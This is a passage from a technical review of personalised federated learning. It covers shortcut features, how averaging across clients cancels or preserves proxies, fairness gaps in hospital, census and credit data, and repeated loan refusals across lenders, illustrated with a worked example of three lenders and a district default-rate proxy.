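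$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}\left[R(\omega(\Psi); D_u) - \lambda\, d(\Psi; D_u)\right]$$

where $R$ is the prediction error on client $u$'s data $D_u$, $\omega$ turns features into predictions, and $d$ measures how much the best classifiers for different environments disagree. The extractor is rewarded for finding features that predict the outcome, but differently in different environments. Each client then trains its own features $\Phi_u$ and classifier $\omega_u$ by minimising

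$$R(\omega_u(\Phi_u); D_u) + \gamma\, I(\Phi_u; \Psi \mid Y)$$

The last term penalises any information that the client's features share with the shortcuts among people with the same outcome $Y$.

The proof that the first stage finds all the shortcuts, and nothing else, applies to linear models when there are more environments than shortcut features. It also requires equal numbers of each outcome, which lenders could arrange by sampling. Labelling the environments correctly would be harder, because they may not know in advance which closure or change in local conditions matters.

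#### What fine-tuning did to two different global models

Tang and colleagues tested FedSDR on digits and clothing in two classes each, with colour as the shortcut, and on land and water birds, which usually appeared on matching backgrounds. Eight clients took part. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the shortcut pointed the same way at every client, and on the coloured pictures it was right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The team then varied how often it was right in the test pictures, from always to never. The table gives the worst accuracy across these tests, in per cent, including results for a later method, FedPIN:

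| Method | Digits | Clothing | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 3.4 | 0.2 | 54.1 |
| The same, then fine-tuning | 15.4 | 11.4 | 54.4 |
| Global model trained to avoid shortcuts | 46.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| The same, then fine-tuning | 14.3 | 11.1 | 60.3 |
| FedSDR | 53.9 | 56.9 | 65.3 |
| FedPIN | 53.6 | 59.8 | 73.8 |

Averaging did not prevent the global digit model from relying on colour. Its accuracy was 3.4 per cent when the colour always indicated the wrong digit, which means that it followed the colour almost every time.

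The first four results for the digits and the birds are especially useful for judging what fine-tuned models inherit from the global model. On the digits, one global model relied on colour and the other hardly did, yet fine-tuning brought both to about 15 per cent, so local data largely decided the result. On the birds, fine-tuning changed almost nothing about the global model's logic, and the model that started with less reliance on the background finished with less. The experiment can't isolate the cause of this difference, because the bird network was much deeper and the tasks differed too.

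The digit scores need some caution because guessing between two classes would be right about half the time. By that standard, the global model that avoided colour had learned almost nothing about shape, and FedSDR had learned only a little more. Fine-tuning may have added the colour shortcut so readily because the model had learned so little about shape.

When Tang and colleagues removed the penalty on shortcuts in the bird experiment, each client trained its own model alone, on its own pictures. The worst accuracy was 43.8 per cent, against 54.1 for the global model, although average accuracy was similar at 66.3 and 68.0 per cent. Federation seems to have reduced reliance on the background, and fine-tuning didn't restore that reliance.

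Another experiment is closer to credit scoring because it used logistic regression. The team generated data with three shared features, three personal ones and six shortcuts, and spread ten training environments over 100 clients. Across 5,000 test environments, fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 85.6 to 96.3 per cent but lowered accuracy in the worst environment from 3.1 to 1.3 per cent. FedSDR averaged 96.1 per cent and never fell below 92.5. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned the useful personal features but kept a harmful dependence on the shortcuts.

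#### FedPIN and the role of shared features

In a follow-up, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Motivated Personalized Federated Invariant Learning with Shortcut-Averse Information-Theoretic Regularization*, proposed FedPIN, which doesn't need environment labels. The revised graph has shared features influence personal ones. Among people with the same outcome, personal features should therefore be correlated with shared features, while shortcuts should not. The clients learn the shared features $\Phi_g$ together, and each client then minimises

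$$R(\omega_u(\Phi_u); D_u) - \lambda\, I(\Phi_u; \Phi_g \mid Y) + \gamma\, H(\Phi_u)$$

The second term rewards a connection with the shared features. The third penalises the total information in the client's features, which discourages the client from adding information unconnected to the shared features. FedPIN did better than FedSDR on the clothing and birds. The team also fine-tuned its own shortcut-averse global model, and the results split as before. The worst accuracy fell from 47.5 to 15.1 per cent on the digits but only from 63.4 to 62.8 per cent on the birds.

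Credit data could easily violate the assumption about shortcuts. If residents of high-default districts miss more payments than other people, even among borrowers who eventually repay, then the district is correlated with missed payments, a shared feature. FedPIN could misclassify the district as a personal feature and keep it. FedSDR's penalty on overlap with the district could also reduce C's use of missed payments. *FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the related assumption that a model can extract perfectly stable features, and allows less stable ones to contribute. Its tests are on images, so they don't show whether this would help a lender.

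### Shortcuts that cancel and shortcuts that all clients share

Wang and colleagues' global digit model relied little on colour, while Tang and colleagues' relied on it heavily. Much of the difference arises because averaging weakens a shortcut whose direction varies between clients but preserves one whose direction is the same across clients.

Wang and colleagues show the first part in a simulation with one real feature and one shortcut. The shortcut was associated with the positive outcome at half the clients and with the negative outcome at the rest. The global model's weight on the shortcut stayed near zero.

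A version with squared error has an exact answer. Let the outcome $y$ be 1 or −1, the real feature be $y$ plus noise, and the shortcut at client $k$ be $c_k y$ plus noise, with both kinds of noise having a variance of 1. If all clients have the same amount of data, the best global weight on the shortcut is

$$w_s = \frac{\bar{c}}{2(1 + \overline{c^2}) - \bar{c}^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average strength of the shortcut and $\overline{c^2}$ the average of its square.

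| Shortcut at the clients | Weight on real feature | Weight on shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions at the two halves | 0.50 | 0 |
| Present at half, absent at the rest | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Same direction at all | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The shortcut disappears only if its average strength is zero. If half the clients have it and the rest have no shortcut, it still gets more than half the weight it would have if every client shared it.

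*Every Client Is an Environment* (2026) tests the same principle by adding an artificial shortcut to real traffic data from Los Angeles. The paper proves an upper limit on how much the shortcut leaks into the shared model. This limit is proportional to the shortcut's average strength across clients, however strong it is at any single client. In the experiment, leakage was about zero when positive and negative shortcuts cancelled out. Clients that trained alone relied more on their shortcuts as the shortcuts became stronger.

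#### Checking whether clients share a shortcut

A federation can check the direction of a shortcut before it trains anything. Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, measure the association between an attribute $A$, such as the background of a picture, and the label $Y$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta = \frac{2\,I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)}$$

$I$ is the information that the two share and $H$ is the uncertainty in each. The researchers calculate the association for each client and for the pooled data. In one dataset, eight clients had an association of 0.45 in one direction, another eight had 0.45 in the opposite direction, and the rest had none. The pooled association was zero. In the bird dataset, 25 of 30 clients had the same association of 0.87, and the pooled figure was 0.67. Federated averaging classified only 31.7 per cent of the worst-off group in that dataset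 correctly. Even a model trained on the pooled pictures classified only 55.1 per cent correctly, because pooling can't cancel a shortcut that most clients share.

Their method, FedDiverse, has the server choose clients with different kinds of imbalance in each round. Each client sends the server three estimates about its data, including the association above. On the bird data, FedDiverse raised accuracy for the worst-off group to 46.5 per cent. But the association has no sign, so two clients with opposite shortcuts send the same number. Lenders could do better by comparing the signed weights that the district default rate gets when each lender fits a model to its own loans.

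*FuseFL* (2024) instead passes one client's data through layers that other clients trained. If the shortcut was absent from those clients' data, their layers shouldn't pass it on. This could filter out C's factory closure, but not a district effect that A and B had also learned.

#### Which result applies to the lenders

Return to the lenders' shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These are the weights that their own loans might give the district default rate, with the global weight that averaging would produce:

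| Pattern | A | B | C | Global model | C after thorough local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction everywhere | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Falls to 0.1 |
| Opposite directions | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | Moves to −0.8 |
| Only at C | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Rises to 1.2 |

In the first row, client C inherits a proxy from the global model, and local training can remove it. In the second, the global model has no proxy, and local training adds one. In the third, C's factory closure gives every client a small proxy. Local training can remove it for A and B, but makes it four times as strong for C.

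All of this requires C to have enough loans from different districts. Without them, C keeps an inherited proxy but can't learn one of its own.

Weights are unlikely to cancel exactly when only a few organisations take part. If each lender's weight were drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the global weight would have a standard deviation of 0.61 for these three lenders, compared with 0.14 for 50 clients of equal size. Experiments with dozens of clients may therefore make averaging look more protective than it would be for a small group of banks.

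District default rates probably resemble the first row. They record past defaults, so a lender would rarely find that borrowers from districts with higher rates are safer. Features tied to a local event or one lender's way of recruiting customers are more likely to resemble the third row.

A global model may not rely on a feature even if the feature predicts the outcome in the same direction at every client. According to Wang and colleagues' appendix, blond hair was associated with women in the training environment for faces, and the pattern was reversed only in testing. The global model's gap was still just 0.2 points. Other hair colours gave no clue to gender, and the rest of the face may have been more useful to the network. Similarly, a global model could give little weight to a district default rate that predicted default in the same direction at every lender, if the lenders' other inputs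 already explained most of the risk.

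## What personalisation changes for the people being scored

Personalisation matters to applicants only where it changes decisions. Researchers have mostly looked for such changes by measuring fairness gaps, which are differences between groups in how often a model gives the favourable decision, either overall or among people with the same true outcome. Few have used loan data. Of the 48 works that Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) found for *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, two used records of credit card defaults. The comparisons below of global and personalised models use hospital, census and criminal records.

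### Fairness gaps in hospital records

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They used records from 42 American hospitals, and from one medical centre whose patients they divided among 20 artificial clients. They personalised with Ditto, which penalises each client's model for moving away from the global one. The table gives the average gap in equalised odds, here the largest difference between racial groups in how often the model predicted death among patients with the same outcome:

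| Records and time of prediction | Stand-alone | Global | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 hospitals, after 24 hours | 0.694 | 0.262 | 0.274 |
| 42 hospitals, after 48 hours | 0.501 | 0.124 | 0.169 |
| One centre, after 24 hours | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.478 |
| One centre, after 48 hours | 0.545 | 0.442 | 0.525 |

Personalised models had smaller gaps than stand-alone ones, but federation accounts for that improvement, since the global model's gaps were smaller still. Across race, sex and age, the personalised gap was larger than the global one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of these differences were small, and the team reports no significant difference in fairness between the two kinds of model after 24 hours. One difference looks more reliable because it was several times the standard deviation between runs. At the single centre, the gap between racial groups in how often the model predicted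 death overall rose from 0.070 to 0.097.

The gaps for race are also noisy. A hospital needed just over 100 deaths to qualify, and the test set was 15 per cent of its records, so the smallest test sets probably contained about 15 deaths spread over several racial groups. If only one patient in a group died, the share of that group's deaths the model correctly predicted would be either 0 or 100 per cent.

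#### Which hospitals gained and lost

The survey also reports that personalisation helped the more biased hospitals and could harm the less biased ones. Hospitals whose stand-alone models had large gaps gained the most compared with training alone. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern when they compare personalised models with the global one, although the correlation was not strong.

Chance explains part of this, as it did for the 51 parties in Chang and Shokri's census study. A hospital whose stand-alone or global gap is overestimated by chance will appear to gain from personalisation.

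#### Reliance on race at the most biased hospital

The team also used integrated gradients to compare how heavily the models relied on race, one of the inputs. At the most biased hospital, the stand-alone model relied on race more than the global model did, and the personalised model resembled the global one.

This is unusually direct evidence that a personalised model can keep the global model's decision logic. The hospital benefited, though, because its own records would have led to heavier reliance on race. Lender C is in the opposite position, because the global model gives the district default rate a lot of weight and the lender's own data give it little. The team shows no attributions for a hospital in Lender C's position. Ditto's penalty also pulls personalised models towards the global one, so the resemblance might be weaker after unrestricted fine-tuning.

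### Fairness gaps in census and criminal records

Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) are more optimistic. In *Friends in Unexpected Places*, they argue that personalisation alone can make models fairer for clients. They treated each American state as a client and compared fine-tuning, a penalty method and three kinds of clustering with the global and stand-alone models. Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives the favourable prediction.

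| Task and groups | Personalised gap compared with stand-alone | Personalised gap compared with global |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, race | Smaller | Smaller with fine-tuning, larger with the other methods |
| Employment, sex | Smaller | Smaller |
| Income, sex | Larger | Slightly smaller |

They attribute the result in the first row to sample size. In most states, employed people who were not white made up about 10 per cent of the records, compared with 35 per cent for employed white people. A model trained on one state's data alone had few examples of this group, and clustering reduced the number of states that could train together. Men and women were more evenly represented in the employment data, so making the model more accurate also made it fairer.

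On the income task, every form of federated training made predictions more accurate but widened the fairness gap compared with each state training its own model. Personalisation reversed only a little of that widening, so training alone would still have been better for a state if only the gap mattered.

*pFedFair* reports results for each client on income data divided by sex and reoffending data divided by race. The personalised models came from pFedMe, which also penalises distance from the shared model. Their gaps between groups were larger than the global model's at six of the ten clients. The average gap rose from 0.250 to 0.271 on the income data and barely changed on the reoffending data, from 0.295 to 0.294. The measure adds the differences for both possible predictions, so a gap of 0.250 means a difference of 12.5 percentage points in favourable predictions.

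Across these studies, whether personalisation narrows or widens gaps depends on the task, the groups and the method.

#### Adding a fairness penalty

Clients reduced their gaps much more when they trained for fairness explicitly. In the method that *pFedFair* proposes, the clients first aim for an accurate global model $f$. Client $i$ then looks for a personalised model $f_i$ that minimises

$$L_i(f_i) + \eta\,\rho(f_i(X), S) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert f_i - f\rVert^2$$

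Here $L_i$ is the error on the client's data and $\rho$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on group membership $S$. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the global model.

The income data included one client whose majority sex differed from that of the federation as a whole. These are its results under three ways of applying a fairness penalty:

| Fairness penalty applied to | Accuracy | Gap |
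|---|---|---|
| The global model | 81.9% | 0.104 |
| A stand-alone model | 81.9% | 0.037 |
| A personalised model, with *pFedFair* | 84.7% | 0.031 |

The client could get most of the reduction by applying the penalty to a stand-alone model. What federation mainly added was accuracy.

*pFedFair* also proves that clients with different mixes of groups may need different models to achieve equal rates of favourable decisions, even when the same inputs predict the outcome in the same way everywhere. Two lenders' fair models could therefore differ even if both lenders have the same evidence about the district default rate.

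A client can also look for a fairer model among those that already exist. Heilmann and colleagues let clients choose from a Rashomon set, while Yang and colleagues build the choice into clustering. Client $i$ joins the cluster whose model $\Theta_k$ minimises

$$\gamma\,F(Z_i,\Theta_k) + (1-\gamma)\,\Psi(Z_i,\Theta_k)$$

where $F$ is the error on the client's data $Z_i$, $\Psi$ is the fairness gap on the same data, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In a test with eight artificial clients, clients 1 and 3 formed a cluster when only accuracy counted, and clients 2 and 5 did when only the gap counted. Lender C could use this rule to find a model with a small gap among its own applicants, but the rule takes no account of which inputs the model uses.

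### Clients with different fairness aims

In all of these studies, clients wanted to reduce the same gap. *Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) instead examined a federation of 20 states with conflicting aims. Ten had data biased mainly by sex and ten by marital status. Some of this bias was already present, and the team removed records to create or increase the rest.

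The models didn't receive sex, marital status or race as inputs, yet their predictions differed between the sexes and between married and unmarried people. Other inputs must have carried related information, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The experiment is therefore closer to the lending example than to the hospital study, in which race was an input. The team didn't identify which inputs acted as proxies.

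One study compared three federated fairness methods with models that each state trained alone, with its own bias correction. One federated method weights the training records, one penalises the gap between groups, and one concentrates on the worst-served group. Only some states got a smaller gap from federation than from their own corrected model, and more states gained accuracy than fairness. Vermont gained consistently, whichever attribute the federation targeted. But when the federation targeted one attribute and a state's main gap was on the other, that main gap often grew.

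Dividing the states into two clusters by aim reduced the gaps for both attributes but slightly lowered accuracy. Clients have to know how their data are biased and reveal it to others to form such clusters. Corbucci and colleagues didn't test models personalised to individual states. They recommend that clients always train a fair model of their own for comparison. Lender C would also learn from this comparison whether it needs the federation to treat its applicants fairly.

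### Why a fairness gap can't reveal a proxy

A lender can narrow a gap without changing how heavily its model relies on a proxy. It can also remove the proxy and widen the gap. Return to model D, which adds one point for each missed payment and one for each percentage point of the district default rate, and model M, which adds six points for each missed payment and ignores the district. Suppose 100 minority and 100 majority applicants apply to one lender:

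| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Live in a 12 per cent district | 60 | 20 |
| Have missed two payments | 50 | 5 |
| Both | 25 | 4 |

Everyone else lives in a 3 per cent district or has missed no payments. The lender refuses applicants who score above the cut-off:

| Model and cut-off | Minority refused | Majority refused | Gap | Effect of moving from a 3 to a 12 per cent district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
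| D, 10 | 60% | 20% | 40 points | +9 |
| D, 13 | 25% | 4% | 21 points | +9 |
| M, 10 | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 0 |

Raising the cut-off for model D nearly halves the gap, although the model still uses the district in the same way. Replacing model D with model M removes the proxy but gives the largest gap of the three, because minority applicants have missed more payments. Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on how well missed payments predict default in each group.

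Yang and colleagues' proof of the benefits of clustering also works by changing the cut-off. Their global and cluster models all compare the same single feature with a cut-off, in the same direction. The global cut-off is a compromise between those that suit two clusters. When each cluster returns to its own cut-off, the gap narrows in one and widens in the other, and the overall gap narrows if the first cluster is large enough.

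A gap between groups can even shrink because the federation uses a proxy more. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) simulated loan decisions for 1,000 clients, 800 from a privileged group and 200 from a disadvantaged one, with opposite rules for who should get a loan in each group. Training two clustered models instead of one global model reduced all three of the paper's gap measures. But each client belonged entirely to one group, so a client's cluster could act as a proxy for group membership. Lenders usually serve several groups, so they couldn't separate people this way.

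A larger gap after personalisation doesn't show that the proxy came from the global model either. Bendoukha, Arcolezi and colleagues (2025) explain in *FADE* that opposing biases from different clients can cancel out in the average, as opposing shortcuts do. Fine-tuning could then widen the gap by bringing back a client's own bias.

#### Gaps within each lender and across all of them

The result also depends on whose applicants the researchers count. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local fairness, which compares groups within each client, from global fairness, which compares them across the whole federation. The paper defines both using equalised odds, but the distinction also applies to approval rates.

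Suppose lender A approves 90 per cent of applicants from each group and C approves 50 per cent, so neither has a gap:

| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 90% |
| C | 200 | 800 | 50% |
| Approved overall | 82% | 58% | |

The overall gap is 24 percentage points because more minority applicants apply to the stricter lender. If both lenders used one model that approved the same share of everyone, there would be no gap. Personalised models can therefore pass a fairness check at every lender and still leave a minority with fewer loans. This could happen because of where people apply, even if no lender uses their district.

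### When every lender refuses the same person

Fairness gaps compare groups, so they don't show whether the same individuals get refused everywhere. The ratio that Bommasani and colleagues use for shared failures can measure this. For refusals by $k$ lenders, it is

$$H = \frac{\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ lenders refuse the same person}]}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[\text{lender } i \text{ refuses}]}$$

Suppose A, B and C each refuse 20 per cent of the same pool of applicants. If their refusals were independent, all three would refuse the same applicant in $0.2^3$, or 0.8 per cent, of cases. If this actually happens in 8 per cent of cases, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 10. The ratio would reach its maximum of 25 if they all refused the same 20 per cent.

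The maximum ratio depends on the share of applicants each lender refuses. For three lenders, it is 4 if each refuses half of its applicants and 400 if each refuses 5 per cent. If two groups of lenders have different refusal rates, the group with the higher ratio doesn't necessarily have more similar models.

The team also calculates a ratio for groups. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of applicants, and each lender refuses 40 per cent of the minority and 15 per cent of everyone else, which is again 20 per cent overall. If the refusals were independent within each group, all three lenders would refuse 6.4 per cent of the minority and 0.34 per cent of the rest, or about 1.55 per cent of all applicants. This gives a ratio of 1.9, so a shared bias of this size would explain only a small part of a ratio of 10. In the team's experiments, too, the effects for individuals were generally larger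 than those for groups.

#### What shared data and shared models did

Training on the same records reliably raised the ratio, most strongly with small samples of census data. Sharing a pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how the team adapted it.

The failures in these experiments were incorrect predictions, not refusals. With the German credit data, one task was to predict whether a loan was good or bad, and the other whether its amount exceeded 2,000, so if both models were wrong about someone, that person had not necessarily been refused two loans.

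Personalised federated models in effect share both data and a model, so the experiments give some reason to expect more repeated refusals than with stand-alone models. Fine-tuned models shared fewer failures than models built on unchanged shared features, so fine-tuning the whole model might lead to fewer repeated refusals than training only a private head. The fairness studies above measure gaps within clients, so they can't confirm either prediction.

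#### How an inherited proxy could increase the overlap

The lending example gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose the same people apply to A and C, both lenders give missed payments a weight of 1, and A gives the district default rate a weight of 1.4. The two inputs are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If C gives the district a weight of $w$, the correlation between the two lenders' scores is

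$$\frac{1 + 1.4w}{\sqrt{(1+1.4^2)(1+w^2)}}$$

Each lender sets its cut-off so that it refuses 20 per cent of applicants:

| C's weight on the district | Correlation of scores | Refused by both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, from its own data | 0.66 | 10.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.77, mostly inherited | 0.96 | 16.7% | 4.2 |

The inherited proxy does not change how many people C refuses, but many more of them are people A also refuses. The share of people with no offer from either lender therefore rises by 6 percentage points. If C had used its own weight, more of the people A refuses because of their district could have got a loan from C.

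### How the choice of baseline changes the ratio

Accurate lenders will often refuse the same people because some applicants are likely to default. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants are high-risk, and each of three lenders refuses 90 per cent of them and about 12 per cent of everyone else, so that each again refuses 20 per cent overall. Even if the lenders decide independently within each group, all three will refuse about 7.5 per cent of applicants.

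The original formula gives a ratio of 9.3 for these lenders, although they share neither data nor a model. If the observed rate is 8 per cent, as in the first example, it is 10 times the rate expected under full independence but only 1.07 times the rate expected under this baseline. A high ratio alone therefore doesn't show that sharing a model has done harm.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some people may deserve to be turned down everywhere, such as someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without passing the bar exam. Counting only mistaken refusals would exclude such cases, but lenders rarely find out whether someone they refused would have repaid.

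Adjusting for more of the applicants' characteristics can hide a shared proxy, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three lenders all use model D with a cut-off of 10 on the applicants in the earlier table. Each lender refuses everyone from the 12 per cent district and nobody from the 3 per cent district. If researchers calculate the expected overlap separately for each district, it will equal the observed overlap and the ratio will be 1. The proxy explains every refusal, but the adjustment includes its effect in the expected overlap.

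Choosing the baseline therefore requires a judgement about which reasons for agreement are acceptable. To test for an inherited district proxy, C could adjust for missed payments but not for the district. It would still need to account for any real difference in risk between districts, using records from borrowers in both.

### Whether repeated refusals are a separate harm

People could face the same refusal everywhere long before lenders used algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues note that hiring managers with the same needs or prejudices may reject the same candidates, but they also cite research in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions. When bias is concentrated like this, a candidate has a better chance at the other firms. In the lending example, averaging spreads the bias out by lowering A's weight on the district from 1.4 to 0.8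 and raising C's from 0.1 to 0.8.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* disagrees with Hedden and Raghavan about how much this loss of alternatives matters. Variety may only move refusals from some people to others, which would support Hedden and Raghavan's view. In the example with A and C, each lender refuses 20 per cent of applicants whichever weight C uses. A lender that adopted a less accurate model just to be different might also refuse more people who would have repaid.

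The best reply from critics of shared algorithms is that a second refusal can harm a person much more than the first. Someone who needs one loan can manage if A refuses and C accepts, but not if both refuse. If C used its own weight for the district instead of the inherited one, 89.3 per cent of people would get at least one offer, rather than 83.3 per cent. Counting each lender's refusals separately would miss this difference.

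This reply is weaker if the extra borrowers are likely to default, since a loan they can't repay may harm them too. Lenders may also have their own reasons to want their models to differ. Bommasani and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that employers competing for the same candidates can do worse when they all use the same algorithm. This may apply less to lenders, who are less often limited to a fixed number of loans.

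The critics have the stronger argument in C's case. C could drop the proxy without accepting riskier borrowers, and would then give some of the people A refuses a real alternative. The critics' argument would be weaker if C had too few loans from different districts to know whether the rate mattered.
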